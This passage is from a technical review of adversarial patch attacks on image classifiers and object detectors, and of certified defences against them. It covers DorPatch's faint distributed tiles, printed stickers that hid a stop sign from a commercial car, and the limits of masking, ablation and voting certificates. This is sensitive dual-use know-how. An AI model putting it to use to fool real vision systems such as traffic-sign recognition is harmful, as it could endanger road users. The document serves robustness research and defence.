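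Saliency explains only part of the patch's success against these defences. Dutta and Zhang found that the point with the highest Grad-CAM value lay outside the patch in about 70% of attacked pictures on average. For ResNet-50, the classifier in the table, the share was only 53.7%, yet the patch got past Jujutsu and Digital Watermarking far more often. The attack also places its patch on an area that supports the true label, so a high value there doesn't necessarily mean that the patch caused it.

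The attacker made all these patches on the undefended classifier, so the high success rates required a large patch but no knowledge of the defences. On another classifier, Swin Transformer Base, the attack succeeded on 99.4% of pictures with a 14% patch, 90.7% with a 4% patch and 72.2% with a 2% patch. The smaller patches were also easier to see, with an SSIM of 0.78 at 4% and 0.64 at 2%, compared with 0.97 at 14%.

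Dutta and Zhang did not test PatchCleanser, but its theorem would still apply because the patch is in one piece. PatchCleanser's formula shows that 36 masks of 107 by 107 pixels are enough to cover every position of an 84-pixel square. Each mask would hide 23% of the picture, so fewer pictures would qualify for a certificate, but this patch would fail on all those that did, however faint it was.

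### Attackers who know the defence

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences for programs that locate people in pictures. Nine of the defences had no certificate, and several of these failed when the attacker designed the patch to defeat them. SAC was easy to bypass. An attacker could get past Local Gradient Smoothing by penalising roughness in the patch, much as DorPatch does with its structural loss.

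*PAD* (2024), which needs no examples of patches, held up best. It uses a large segmentation model to look for regions that don't fit their surroundings, and Zheng and colleagues think this makes it hard for an attacker to compute useful gradients. They attribute DIFFender's relative strength to the randomness of its image generator. These explanations are only partly reassuring, because Digital Watermarking has no usable gradients either and an adaptive attack still defeated it. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per picture.

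Jedi may have a more lasting advantage. Zheng and colleagues argue that a patch needs high entropy to work well, so an attacker who lowers the entropy also weakens the patch. Jedi was the most effective of the six defences against the Invisible Adversarial Patch, but the patch still succeeded on 78.6% of pictures.

The benchmark also included patches that look like ordinary images, such as a dog. SAC barely improved the detection of people under these patches. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to SAC's training data. The common explanation is that natural-looking patches contain less fine, high-frequency detail, but they found little difference in frequency between these and other patches. When they retrained SAC on more varied data, its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding people correctly, rose from about 69 to 77 under natural-looking patches. SAC might therefore also learn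 to find faint patches if its training included them, but nobody seems to have tried this.

Some defences allow for several patches. *SpaNN* distinguished attacked ImageNet pictures from clean ones with about 97% accuracy, whether there were one, two or four patches. The accuracy of Themis, which assumes a single patch, fell from 98% with one patch to 58% with four. All these patches were conspicuous 32-by-32-pixel squares. One of DorPatch's 7-by-7 tiles would affect at least 36 positions in ResNet-50's first layer, and SpaNN needs only four strong neighbouring activations to form a cluster. The tiles are therefore large enough for SpaNN to detect, but they may be too faint.

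SpaNN's developers also trained patches to evade it, but only single patches against a person detector. The patches that evaded SpaNN more often were worse at hiding people. They also evaded Jedi and Themis, which they were not optimised against, more often than the adaptive attacks reported by those defences' developers. *Saliuitl* (Victorica, Dán and Sandberg, 2025) extends the approach from detecting patches to removing them, whatever their number and shape, and describes the method as robust to attackers who know it in full.

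Other recent defences have mostly faced conspicuous or natural-looking patches:

- Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Masking*, blur the areas that most strongly activate the features behind a prediction. On compact patches with a 3% budget, accuracy was 95.9%, compared with 90.3% for PatchCleanser. They leave adaptive attacks to later work.
- *PatchBlock* (2026), a defence for small devices, faced LaVAN and two other conspicuous patches.
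- Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, trained detectors on ten ready-made visible patches and tested them with and without added camera-like noise.
- *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) does include adaptive attacks. Its defence, combined with adversarial training, also kept average precision at 89.6 or higher under natural-looking patches.

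*Adversarial Patch EXterminator*, a 2026 defence, comes closest to addressing faint patches. According to the paper, existing methods struggle with patches that are tiny, irregular or similar to the background, and DorPatch's tiles are small and blend into it. But the defence begins by drawing boxes around suspicious regions, and a box around thirty scattered tiles could contain most of the picture.

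As of December 2026, the only published tests of a faint, distributed patch against uncertified defences appear to be those by He and colleagues. The tests cover two filters from 2018 and 2019 and two adversarially trained networks.

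## Physical tests and transfer to unseen models

Printing a digital patch alters its colours, and photographing the print adds noise, blur and a new viewing angle before the image reaches the classifier. DorPatch still worked in the one physical test that He and colleagues ran, but the printed patches were visible.

### DorPatch on printed street signs

He and colleagues printed two ImageNet photographs of street signs and stuck them to a wall. They chose pictures that PatchCleanser could certify in digital form. For each one they made a DorPatch patch with a 12% budget, enough for 122 tiles, and kept all the tiles on the sign. So that the patch would still work on camera, they optimised it over random changes in colour, brightness, angle, size and sharpness, a method called expectation over transformation. They compared it with the compact IAP patch from 2022.

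They filmed the prints with an iPhone 13 Pro from 0.4 and 0.7 metres away, at angles of up to 30 degrees and in light of varying brightness and colour. Each evaluation used 1,000 video frames, cropped around the centre. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each PatchCleanser setting.

| PatchCleanser setting | DorPatch | IAP (compact) | No attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0.0 | 16.0 | 100.0 |
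| 3% | 2.4 | 91.4 | 100.0 |
| 6% | 1.4 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
| 12% | 2.1 | 66.4 | 100.0 |

Printing hardly weakened DorPatch, since PatchCleanser's accuracy against digital patches with the same budget was 1.0%. But all the frames show one of two signs, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the test provides little evidence of how often the attack would work on other signs. Even if the attack failed on a quarter of all printed signs, it would work on both of two randomly chosen signs more than half the time.

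The conditions also favoured the attacker, who knew the classifier and had made each patch for that picture. Both targets were flat, and one phone filmed them from less than a metre away. The classifier only had to recognise a street sign among 1,000 kinds of object, so the test doesn't show that a patch can turn a stop sign into a speed limit sign. He et al. expect DorPatch to work on uneven objects and faces too, but they did not test either. They also don't report the CRPE for the filmed signs, so it is unknown whether printed patches still produce false certificates.

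For IAP, accuracy was lowest in the 12% setting, which is odd because this is the only setting designed for a patch that large. The certificate covers a single 12% square on the digital picture. It doesn't extend to video frames of the physical sign, because each frame is a new picture with its own angle, light and crop. Perhaps the larger masks hid too much of the sign in some frames, or the patch filled more than 12% of the crop.

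### What printing does to a faint patch

He and colleagues liken their printed patches to green fluorescent stains scattered around the edge of the sign. They call their digital patches nearly invisible but their physical ones only inconspicuous. They don't report the amplitude limit they used for the prints or how much the patched signs differed from the originals, and they didn't ask observers whether the patches were noticeable. The physical test is therefore evidence for a distributed patch that is robust to occlusion, but not for a faint one.

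Printing and photographing a patch changes its colours, which gives an attacker good reason to use stronger ones. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared digital patches with photographs of the same patches printed on an industrial machine. On average, 99.3% of the pixels differed, and the largest difference in each patch averaged 221 on a scale of 0 to 255. They also photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under controlled conditions. From one photograph to the next, 78% of the pixels changed, and the largest change averaged 75. These maxima describe the worst pixel rather than a typical one, but a common limit for faint attacks is a change of only 8 in any pixel.

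The patches lost most of their effect when printed, even though their amplitude was not limited. Without a patch, two object detectors (programs that locate and label objects in a scene) had an average confidence of 0.97 in the objects. Digital patches lowered it to 0.66, but printed ones lowered it only to 0.90.

A faint patch can still work despite random camera noise. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over a tile's 49 pixels reduces it by a factor of seven, so a slight tint across a whole tile can survive noise that would hide fine texture. A printer's colour error is harder to overcome because it shifts all pixels of the same colour in the same way and does not average out.

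A faint tile must also match the surface around it. It reproduces the original sign with a small change, so a slightly wrong colour or position can introduce an error larger than the change. This may weaken the attack and make the tile easier to see. The target in the DorPatch test was itself a print, so its colours were probably easier to match than those of a real, reflective road sign. He et al. suggest optimising the patch to tolerate small errors in the position of each piece, but they did not include such errors in the random changes they used.

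Distance also removes detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed decals for vehicle roofs to fool cameras overhead. Their decal is two metres wide, with 256 dots along each side. Each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres and so averages about seven dots in each direction. The same happens to DorPatch's tiles at a distance. If a picture of a sign is 32 tiles wide and the camera records it only 32 pixels wide, each tile becomes a single pixel.

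Shrestha and colleagues also measured which colours their printer could reproduce and restricted the attack to those. In simulation, this made the attack stronger against three of six image-segmentation models and weaker against some others. Their test with printed decals found no effect, but its upper bound on the success rate was 13.3%, which does not rule out the 12.1% they had found in simulation.

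Faint changes to an image can sometimes survive printing. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed pictures with imperceptible changes and classified them through a phone camera, an experiment cited in *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025). *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) reports that many of the pictures still fooled the classifier, but the camera's distance and angle did not vary.

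Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) introduced RP2 in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They covered a whole stop sign with a subtly altered poster, which fooled their classifier in every test, both from fixed positions and from a moving car. To critics, the poster looked like a faded stop sign. In both experiments, the attacker could change the whole printed surface. An attacker limited to a few per cent of the pixels probably has to change each one more.

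A more visible patch is also easier for a filter to find. Zheng and colleagues took 540 frames of 30 kinds of printed patches from three to nine metres away. Defences that had worked on digital patches generally worked on the printed ones too, and Local Gradient Smoothing removed them effectively. PAD did worse than in the digital tests because it often mistook people for patches. Nobody seems to have tested DorPatch's printed patches against such filters, so its digital success against Local Gradient Smoothing may not carry over to print.

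### Preparation time and unknown classifiers

Preparing the physical attack took He and colleagues about 30 minutes with DorPatch and 5 minutes with IAP. Most of the extra time went into cutting out the pieces, which an attacker can do beforehand. Attaching them took only one or two minutes, so having many pieces is inconvenient but not a serious obstacle, at least on a flat print within easy reach.

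DorPatch succeeds much less often when the attacker lacks access to the target classifier. In a digital test on ImageNet with a 6% budget, He and colleagues made patches for DenseNet121 and tried them on ResNet50. The attack succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with about 99% for the same budget when the attacker had full access to the classifier. They think DorPatch fits its patches too closely to one network, and they plan to optimise over several networks at once.

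The test covers one pair of networks and doesn't appear to include PatchCleanser. To fool a defended classifier, a transferred patch would have to cause a wrong label that persists under masking on a network the attacker had never used. Image dropout prepares the patch for masks only on the network the attacker has.

Other attacks lose much more of their effectiveness when used on a new model. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an older attack called SIB, which optimises the pixels of a poster so that detectors classify it as a stop sign. In simulation, SIB succeeded 98.6% of the time on the detector it was made for, but less than 5% of the time on five of seven others.

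He et al. conclude that, for now, keeping the model secret is the best general protection against DorPatch. Secrecy would reduce the risk, but an attack that works almost half the time on an unknown network is still a serious threat. Relying on secrecy also gives up the main advantage of a certificate, which is that it doesn't depend on secrecy.

### Stickers on real road signs

RP2 is the best-known physical attack with separate pieces. Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. They photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the attack succeeded in all of them. They then drove towards the sign at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth video frame. The attack succeeded in 84.8% of those frames. Against a second classifier, a similar set of stickers succeeded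 in 80% of the fixed positions and 87.5% of the frames from the car.

Eykholt and colleagues built both classifiers themselves and cropped the pictures by hand so that the sign was always in the right place. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the chosen label an average of 70% of the time on one classifier and 60% on the other. The stickers were meant to pass as graffiti rather than go unnoticed.

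A car's vision system has to detect a sign before it can classify it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. Eykholt and colleagues then adapted RP2 to hide stop signs from a detector. With one sticker near the top of the sign and another near the bottom, a newer version of YOLO missed the sign in 85.0% of frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. Faster R-CNN, which they had not used to make the stickers, missed it in 58.9% indoors and 18.9% outdoors.

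The stickers did especially badly when part of the sign was outside the camera's view, and the detector very often found the sign in those cases. A poster covering the whole sign did not have this problem, which Eykholt and colleagues think is because some of the altered surface always stayed in view. RP2's patches often failed in a similar way under PatchCleanser's masks, so an attacker on the road may need pieces that still work when partly hidden, even if the car has no masking defence.

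### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using whole printed signs rather than separate pieces. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference. They tried to hide stop signs and speed limit signs from four recent car models. They recreated RP2 and two other attacks, made each one with two research detectors, and drove past every altered sign three times. Of the 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign, 28 had no effect.

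One of the two successes was RP2, which uses separate stickers. The stickers that Wang and colleagues made with Faster R-CNN hid a stop sign from one car on all three runs. Stickers made with YOLO did not fool that car, and neither version fooled the other car that recognised stop signs. Three runs is a small sample, since an attack that works half the time would succeed on all three one time in eight. The cars also travelled at only 5 mph, on a parking roof in sunny weather.

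Three of the four cars, including the one that RP2 fooled, remembered a sign after detecting it. They still had it in memory a minute after the researchers had hidden it, and forgot it only once they had driven past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed during the whole approach, while one who wants a false sign to appear needs to succeed only once. Suppose the approach has m stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and remember a sign, and an attack succeeds in stretch i with probability fᵢ. Wang and colleagues estimate the overall chances as

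hiding a sign: f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

making a sign appear: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of working in each of five stretches of the approach, it has a 3% chance of hiding a sign in all five and a 97% chance of making a sign appear in at least one. When Wang and colleagues tested RP2 outdoors on the detector it was made for, it hid the sign in 56.8% of frames on average across all distances, but by their formula the success rate for a whole approach was 6.6%.

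DorPatch changes a label instead of hiding an object, so neither formula applies directly. Its effect on such a car would depend on whether a later reading replaces an earlier one, a question Wang and colleagues leave to future work.

Later field tests on cars have not used faint, distributed patches. Ma and colleagues made two production cars display false signs in 97% of runs, with ten runs per scenario, but they used a single poster that was 60 centimetres wide and not faint. Only 41% of the people they asked thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) comes closer to a distributed patch by altering the edges of traffic signs, where a small mask could not cover the whole change. It tested the attack with printed signs photographed from several distances and angles, but on research networks rather than a car.

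Most physical tests are also hard to compare. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises the field for reporting isolated successes that do not show where a patch stops working. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes testing one fixed patch under controlled changes of view in a digital reconstruction of a real scene. This could show how far away DorPatch's tiles stop working.

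As of December 2026, the clearest demonstration of a distributed patch against a deployed system appears to be RP2's success against that one car, achieved with conspicuous stickers. No one seems to have published a test of DorPatch, or of any other faint, distributed patch, on a commercial system.

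## Certificates that allow several patches or scattered pixels

Certified defences can cover patches split into several pieces, but they then have lower accuracy, need much more computing time, or certify against only a few dozen changed pixels. DorPatch's 3% patches change about 1,500 pixels in thirty places, and none of the methods below comes close to certifying against that on ImageNet.

### PatchCleanser with several masks at once

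Xiang and colleagues extend PatchCleanser to K patches by applying K masks at a time. If the masks can cover any single patch, some combination of K masks hides all K patches. The one-patch proof then applies, with that combination replacing the single mask m\*. Since each of the two rounds applies K masks, the classifier must label the clean picture correctly under every combination of 2K masks.

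They tested this with two patches on 500 randomly chosen images from each dataset. One of the datasets was ImageNette, which consists of ten ImageNet classes. The table gives certified robust accuracy in per cent.

| Threat model | ImageNet | ImageNette | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One square patch of 2% | 63.2 | 95.6 | 91.2 |
| Two square patches of 1% each | 45.8 | 89.2 | 76.6 |

The attacker controls the same number of pixels in both rows, but the defender has to hide more of the picture in the second row. With 36 mask positions, PatchCleanser's formula gives masks 64 pixels wide for the single patch and 55 pixels wide for each of the smaller patches. Certification requires two of the larger masks, which hide up to 16% of the picture, or four of the smaller masks, which hide up to 24%.

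The number of masked pictures also grows quickly:

| Patches | First-round predictions | Different masked pictures to check for a certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 36 | 666 |
| 2 | 630 | 66,675 |
| 3 | 7,140 | 2,390,829 |

He and colleagues estimate that certification takes even more predictions, about 198,000 for two patches and 25.5 million for three. They count every pair of mask combinations, although many pairs hide the same pixels. For instance, masks A and B followed by C and D give the same picture as A and C followed by B and D. Removing the duplicates reduces the number of predictions, but a computer that runs the classifier 1,000 times a second would still need about a minute per picture for two patches and 40 minutes for three.

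Because this takes so much computation, He and colleagues tested DorPatch only against the first round of the two-mask version. With a 3% budget on ImageNet, robust accuracy was between 15.6% and 16.3%, about four to six points higher than with single masks. With a 6% budget, it was at most 4.3%. The second round might have recovered more labels, but an attacker who expected pairs of masks could also train the patch against more blanked-out squares. The test shows that a second mask in the first round does little against thirty tiles, but it doesn't measure the full defence.

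The guarantee for two patches doesn't cover thirty tiles, and the problem with extending it that far depends on the size of the masks. With 36 large masks, the attacker can put one tile under each of 30 masks, and hiding all the tiles removes about five sixths of the picture. Certification would take 60 masks, but using all 36 already leaves the picture blank.

Small masks avoid this problem. If the tiles always lie on a fixed grid, the defender can use 1,024 masks that each cover one tile. Thirty of them hide only 3% of the picture and sixty hide 6%, which a good classifier can often tolerate. But there are more than 10⁵⁷ ways to choose thirty masks, and the certificate would require checking every choice of sixty.

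Defences that count votes don't have to try combinations, so their computing time stays the same as patches are added. In column smoothing with 19-pixel bands, a patch 22 pixels wide touches 40 of the 224 views, so two such patches touch at most 80. The true label then needs a lead of more than 160 votes. Three patches would raise this to more than 240, which is impossible with 224 votes, so the proof cannot cover three patches of this width.

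Some recent certificates depend even more heavily on there being only one patch. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) defends classifiers that give a picture several labels, such as "car" and "bicycle". Suppose a patch in the left corner could remove "car" and a patch in the right corner could remove "bicycle". A single patch can't be in both corners, so the defence can guarantee that at least one label remains, but an attacker with two patches could remove both. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a dedicated certificate for several patches since 2024, apart from the extension that *MRCert* sketches without a proof.

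### Showing a few random pixels

A defender can also show the classifier a small random part of the image and rely on most such parts missing the attacked pixels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use this idea to get a sparse (L0) certificate, which covers changes to any ρ pixels, wherever they are and whatever their new colours.

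Their method, randomised ablation, keeps k of the picture's d pixels, chosen at random, and hides the rest. A classifier trained on such views labels each one, and the most common label wins. The proof compares the clean and attacked pictures when the same k pixels are kept:

1. If none of the kept pixels is among the ρ changed ones, the two views are identical and get the same label.
2. The chance that a view contains at least one changed pixel is

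   Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

   where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of d.
3. The attack can therefore change the share of views that get any particular label by at most Δ.
4. If the true label's share p on the clean picture satisfies p − Δ > 0.5, it still has a majority after the attack.

Levine and Feizi estimate p from 10,000 random views because there are far too many to try. The resulting certificate holds with 95% confidence, whereas PatchCleanser's holds with certainty.

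For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, d = 50,176. With k = 1,000 and ρ = 16, Δ is about 28%, so the classifier must give the true label on at least 78% of the views. Levine and Feizi tested three values of k on 400 pictures. In the table, the first median counts misclassified pictures as worse than zero, and the second leaves them out. The last column is calculated from the formula and gives the largest number of changed pixels for which Δ stays below one half.

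| Pixels shown | Accuracy (%) | Median certificate, all pictures | Median, correctly labelled pictures | Highest possible certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 52.8 | 0 pixels | 63 pixels | 69 pixels |
| 1,000 | 61.0 | 16 pixels | 33 pixels | 34 pixels |
| 2,000 | 62.5 | 11 pixels | 16 pixels | 17 pixels |

The best median, 16 pixels, is about 1% of the roughly 1,500 pixels in a 3% patch. A better classifier would raise the overall median, but the medians for correctly labelled pictures are already close to the limit. Certifying many more pixels would require showing fewer in each view. For Δ to stay below one half with 1,505 changed pixels, a view could show at most 22 of the picture's 50,176 pixels. The classifier would then have to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object using only 22 scattered pixels, and label almost 99% of the views correctly.

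A classifier may withstand larger attacks than its certificate guarantees. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi's median certificate was 8 pixels. An attack that used only the classifier's outputs had to change a median of 31 pixels to succeed, though a stronger attack might need fewer.

The result also depends on whether the classifier can tell which pixels are hidden. Levine and Feizi mark hidden pixels with a special value that differs from every colour. An earlier method replaced them with random colours, and its median certificate on ImageNet covered a single colour channel of one pixel.

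### Showing random blocks

A sparse certificate covers attacks that DorPatch can't make, because DorPatch changes whole tiles. A defender could exploit this by showing the classifier random blocks instead of random pixels. The following numbers are illustrative, not published results.

Divide a 224-by-224 picture into 1,024 blocks of 7 by 7 pixels. The attacker changes 30 blocks, a budget of about 3%, and each view shows 20 random blocks. The same formula gives

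Δ = 1 − C(994, 20) / C(1024, 20) ≈ 0.45

About 45% of the views contain an attacked block, so the true label must win more than about 95% of the views on the clean picture. The requirement is slightly lower if the remaining votes are spread over many labels, because the attacker must then raise a rival label from a very small share. Levine and Feizi prove a second condition for this case, which requires p − Δ to exceed the runner-up's share plus Δ. A true label with 92% of the views and a runner-up with 1% would meet this condition.

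Each view still shows about 2% of the picture, as in Levine and Feizi's best ImageNet setting, and the limit is still 34 attacked units. But each unit is now a block of 49 pixels, so the limit in pixels rises from 34 to 1,666.

However, the classifier probably gets less information about the object from twenty small blocks than from 1,000 pixels spread over the whole picture, because neighbouring pixels look much alike. Even with the scattered pixels, the method labelled only 61% of pictures correctly, even though the true label only had to be the most common one. A 95% majority is a much stricter requirement, so the certified accuracy would probably be low.

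The certificate also depends on the attacker's tiles lining up with the defender's blocks. A tile shifted by half its width in both directions touches four blocks, so thirty such tiles can touch 120. The share of views with an attacked block then rises to about 92%, and certification becomes impossible. To make it possible again, the defender would have to show only five blocks, or 245 pixels, at a time. DorPatch's digital tiles lie on a fixed 7-by-7 grid, but an attacker who knew about this defence could move them, and a printed patch seen through a camera won't line up with any grid.

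### Dividing the pixels among many classifiers

In randomised ablation, the same changed pixel appears in many different views. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by giving each pixel to only one classifier. Their method, feature partition aggregation, trains T small classifiers on separate sets of pixels and lets them vote. One changed pixel can alter at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. The number of pixels the certificate covers is therefore

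r = ⌊lead / 2⌋

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the lead is reduced by one if the runner-up would win a tie. If the true label has 100 votes and its nearest rival has 40, no change to 30 pixels can alter the result. The proof involves no random sampling, so it holds with certainty.

Hammoudeh and Lowd got the best results on images by giving each classifier every Tth pixel, so that its pixels were spread across the whole image. On CIFAR-10, this raised certified accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points over a random division of the pixels.

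Feature partition aggregation also adds a run-off between the two leading labels. Every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher, so classifiers that first chose another label still affect the result. On CIFAR-10, the run-off raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13. Randomised ablation reached 7 pixels in its original form and 10 with a tighter proof that other researchers published later. With 115 classifiers, feature partition aggregation took about 7 milliseconds to certify a picture, compared with more than 5 seconds for ablation.

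Hammoudeh and Lowd also compared their method with defences designed for a single patch. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 24 changed pixels, for the least and most favourable of eight rectangular shapes.

| Defence | Least favourable shape (%) | Most favourable shape (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Column smoothing | 0.0 | 72.7 |
| BagCert | 43.1 | 60.2 |
| Randomised ablation, tighter proof | 37.3 | 37.3 |
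| Feature partition aggregation | 41.6 | 41.6 |

The figures for the last two defences also hold if the attacker scatters the 24 pixels or divides them among any number of patches. Despite this wider guarantee, feature partition aggregation is only 1.5 points behind BagCert's result for its worst shape. It is much further behind PatchCleanser, which certified 89.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures against one square patch of about the same area. Part of that gap comes from the networks, since PatchCleanser used a large pre-trained vision transformer and Hammoudeh and Lowd used small networks that take about a minute to train.

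On pictures this small, a certificate against scattered pixels comes close to the budgets that attackers use. A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, so 24 pixels are 2.3% of it and a 3% budget is about 30 pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd used 180 classifiers for this test, and each received only five or six pixels. The classifiers' votes certify 41.6% of the pictures, which is remarkable, although CIFAR-10 has only ten classes.

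ImageNet is much harder. To withstand 1,505 changed pixels, the winning label must lead by at least 3,010 votes, which requires at least that many classifiers. Each would see at most 17 pixels, even fewer than the 22 that randomised ablation allows. Hammoudeh and Lowd did not test on ImageNet, and they note that earlier work on defences against tampered training data had avoided it because training on it takes so much computation.

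The same method could use blocks. If the 1,024 blocks from the earlier illustration were divided among 100 classifiers, each would receive about ten, and 30 attacked blocks could change at most 30 votes. The true label would need to win by more than 60 votes, for instance 81 to 19. Tiles that straddle block boundaries would also defeat this certificate, since 30 of them could affect all 100 classifiers.

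*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) gives another sparse certificate that needs no random sampling. It gave better results than randomised ablation for most numbers of changed pixels on MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of small pictures of clothes. Classifying these images is much easier than classifying photographs into 1,000 classes.

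### Calculating the worst case inside the network

A defender can calculate how far changed pixels could move the network's scores, instead of counting every affected view as lost. Chiang and colleagues adapted their interval method from compact patches to k scattered pixels, without trying each possible set of positions.

The change affects only the first layer, where each neuron computes a weighted sum of pixels. An attacker who can change k pixels shifts this sum most by choosing those with the largest absolute weights. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, the shift is at most the total of those k absolute weights. The method uses this bound to set the neuron's interval, then handles the later layers as before.

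The result is safe but pessimistic, because it lets the attacker choose a different set of k pixels for each neuron, whereas a real attacker has to choose one set for the whole network. The problem is worst for convolutional networks, where each first-layer neuron may take input from only nine pixels. With k = 10, the calculation lets the attacker control all nine pixels of every one of these neurons at once. Chiang and colleagues enlarged the area that each first-layer neuron covers to reduce the problem, but certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still only 13.8% for a convolutional network, compared with 25.6% for a simple fully connected one.

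Against ten changed pixels, the method certified 86.8% of MNIST images, compared with 29.2% for randomised ablation. On CIFAR-10 it certified only 25.6%, compared with 45.0% for randomised ablation, and its clean accuracy was only 37.0%. Chiang and colleagues do not expect the method to scale to ImageNet in its current form.

More recent work tightens these calculations and applies them to ordinary networks. Fast methods for bounding a network's output work with convex sets, which contain every point between any two of their members. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) addresses the problem that the set of pictures with at most t changed pixels isn't convex. If one picture is changed at pixel A and another at pixel B, their average is changed at both, which can exceed the limit of t.

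A picture belongs to the smallest convex set containing all the allowed pictures exactly when every pixel stays within its range and the pixels' fractional changes add up to at most t. A pixel's fractional change is its change divided by the largest change possible in that direction.

For a linear function, the worst case over this set is the sum of the t largest single-pixel effects. Suppose changing one pixel can lower a score by 0.5, another by 0.3, and each of 98 others by 0.1. An attacker who may change two pixels can lower the score by at most 0.8. A calculation that lets all 100 pixels vary would give a bound of 10.6, and one that uses only the limit on the sum of fractions would give 1.0. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added the exact calculation to an existing verification program, the program ran about three times as fast on average on the hardest tests.

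Such programs aim to settle the question completely, either by proving that no set of t pixels can change the label or by finding one that does. The main obstacle is the number of sets, since a 28-by-28 picture has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. The programs therefore use larger sets, chosen so that every set of five lies inside at least one of them, as with a covering mask set. For instance, the three sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8.

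Deng, He and colleagues (2026), in *FocusBranch*, make the groups more flexible. Earlier programs required all the changed pixels to lie inside one group. Deng and colleagues require only that some number of them do, and let the rest lie anywhere. Their program calculates a bound for each case and, where the bound is too loose, splits the case into smaller ones:

- If the group is larger than the number of changes that must fall inside it, the program divides it into smaller overlapping groups.
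- If the group contains exactly that many pixels, the program adds one more changed pixel and considers each possible position for it.
- If all five positions are fixed and the bound still fails, an exact solver either proves the case safe or finds a successful attack.

The method saves time because a single proof about a small group can cover a vast number of larger sets. With five changed pixels, the program verified 87.2% of candidate cases on fully connected networks in an average of 75 seconds, and 85.9% on convolutional networks in an average of 151 seconds. The strongest earlier program verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively.

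The tests used small networks and pictures from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Five pixels are 0.6% of an MNIST picture. For an ImageNet picture, the number of ways to choose 1,505 pixels has more than 2,900 digits. Exact verification is therefore useful for small models and a few changed pixels, but not yet for a distributed patch on a photograph.

### Whether a limit on amplitude helps

Like masking, ablation and partition voting do not benefit from limiting the attacker to faint changes, because the proofs for all three rely on some views being completely free of changes.

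Methods that calculate bounds can use a limit on amplitude. Chiang and colleagues let each attacked pixel range from 0 to 1, but a narrower range would narrow the intervals in the first layer by the same factor. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen's theorem already allows a separate range for every pixel. To limit both area and amplitude, a defender could set each pixel's range to its original value plus or minus ε and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged.

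The gain is large but insufficient. With ε = 16/255, sixteen faint pixels can change a weighted sum about as much as one pixel that goes from black to white, if their weights are similar. By this rough measure, 1,505 faint pixels count as about 94 unrestricted ones. Even at ε = 8/255 they count as about 47, while Deng and colleagues report results for five pixels on much smaller pictures. The comparison covers only the first layer, so it is only a guide to how a deep network would behave.

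Randomised smoothing with added noise offers another route, because its certificate limits only the distance between the clean and attacked pictures. The location of the changed pixels doesn't matter, so a faint distributed patch is inside the threat model if its total change is small enough. If the patch changes all three colours of 1,505 pixels by δ, the distance is

δ × √(3 × 1,505) ≈ 67δ

Ghiasi and colleagues found an average radius of 1.04 on ImageNet at their highest noise level. That radius would cover a patch occupying 3% of the picture, wherever its pieces were, if each colour value changed by no more than about 4/255. At the same radius, changes spread evenly over the whole picture could be only about 0.7/255 per value. Limiting the patch's area therefore allows usefully larger changes to be covered, although the smoothing method itself doesn't use that limit.

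Stronger patches soon exceed what smoothing can certify. At 8/255 the distance is about 2.1, so with noise of standard deviation 1, the classifier would have to give the true label for more than 98% of the noisy copies. At 16/255 the distance is about 4.2, and the classifier would have to give the true label for all but about one copy in 80,000.

DorPatch limits its changes using the same distance measure as the smoothing certificate, so the certificate might already cover some of its faintest digital patches. He and colleagues do not give the value of their limit, but measuring the patches that their published code produces would show how many fall within the certified radius. It wouldn't test how well the attack works against a smoothed classifier, because the patches were optimised for an ordinary one.

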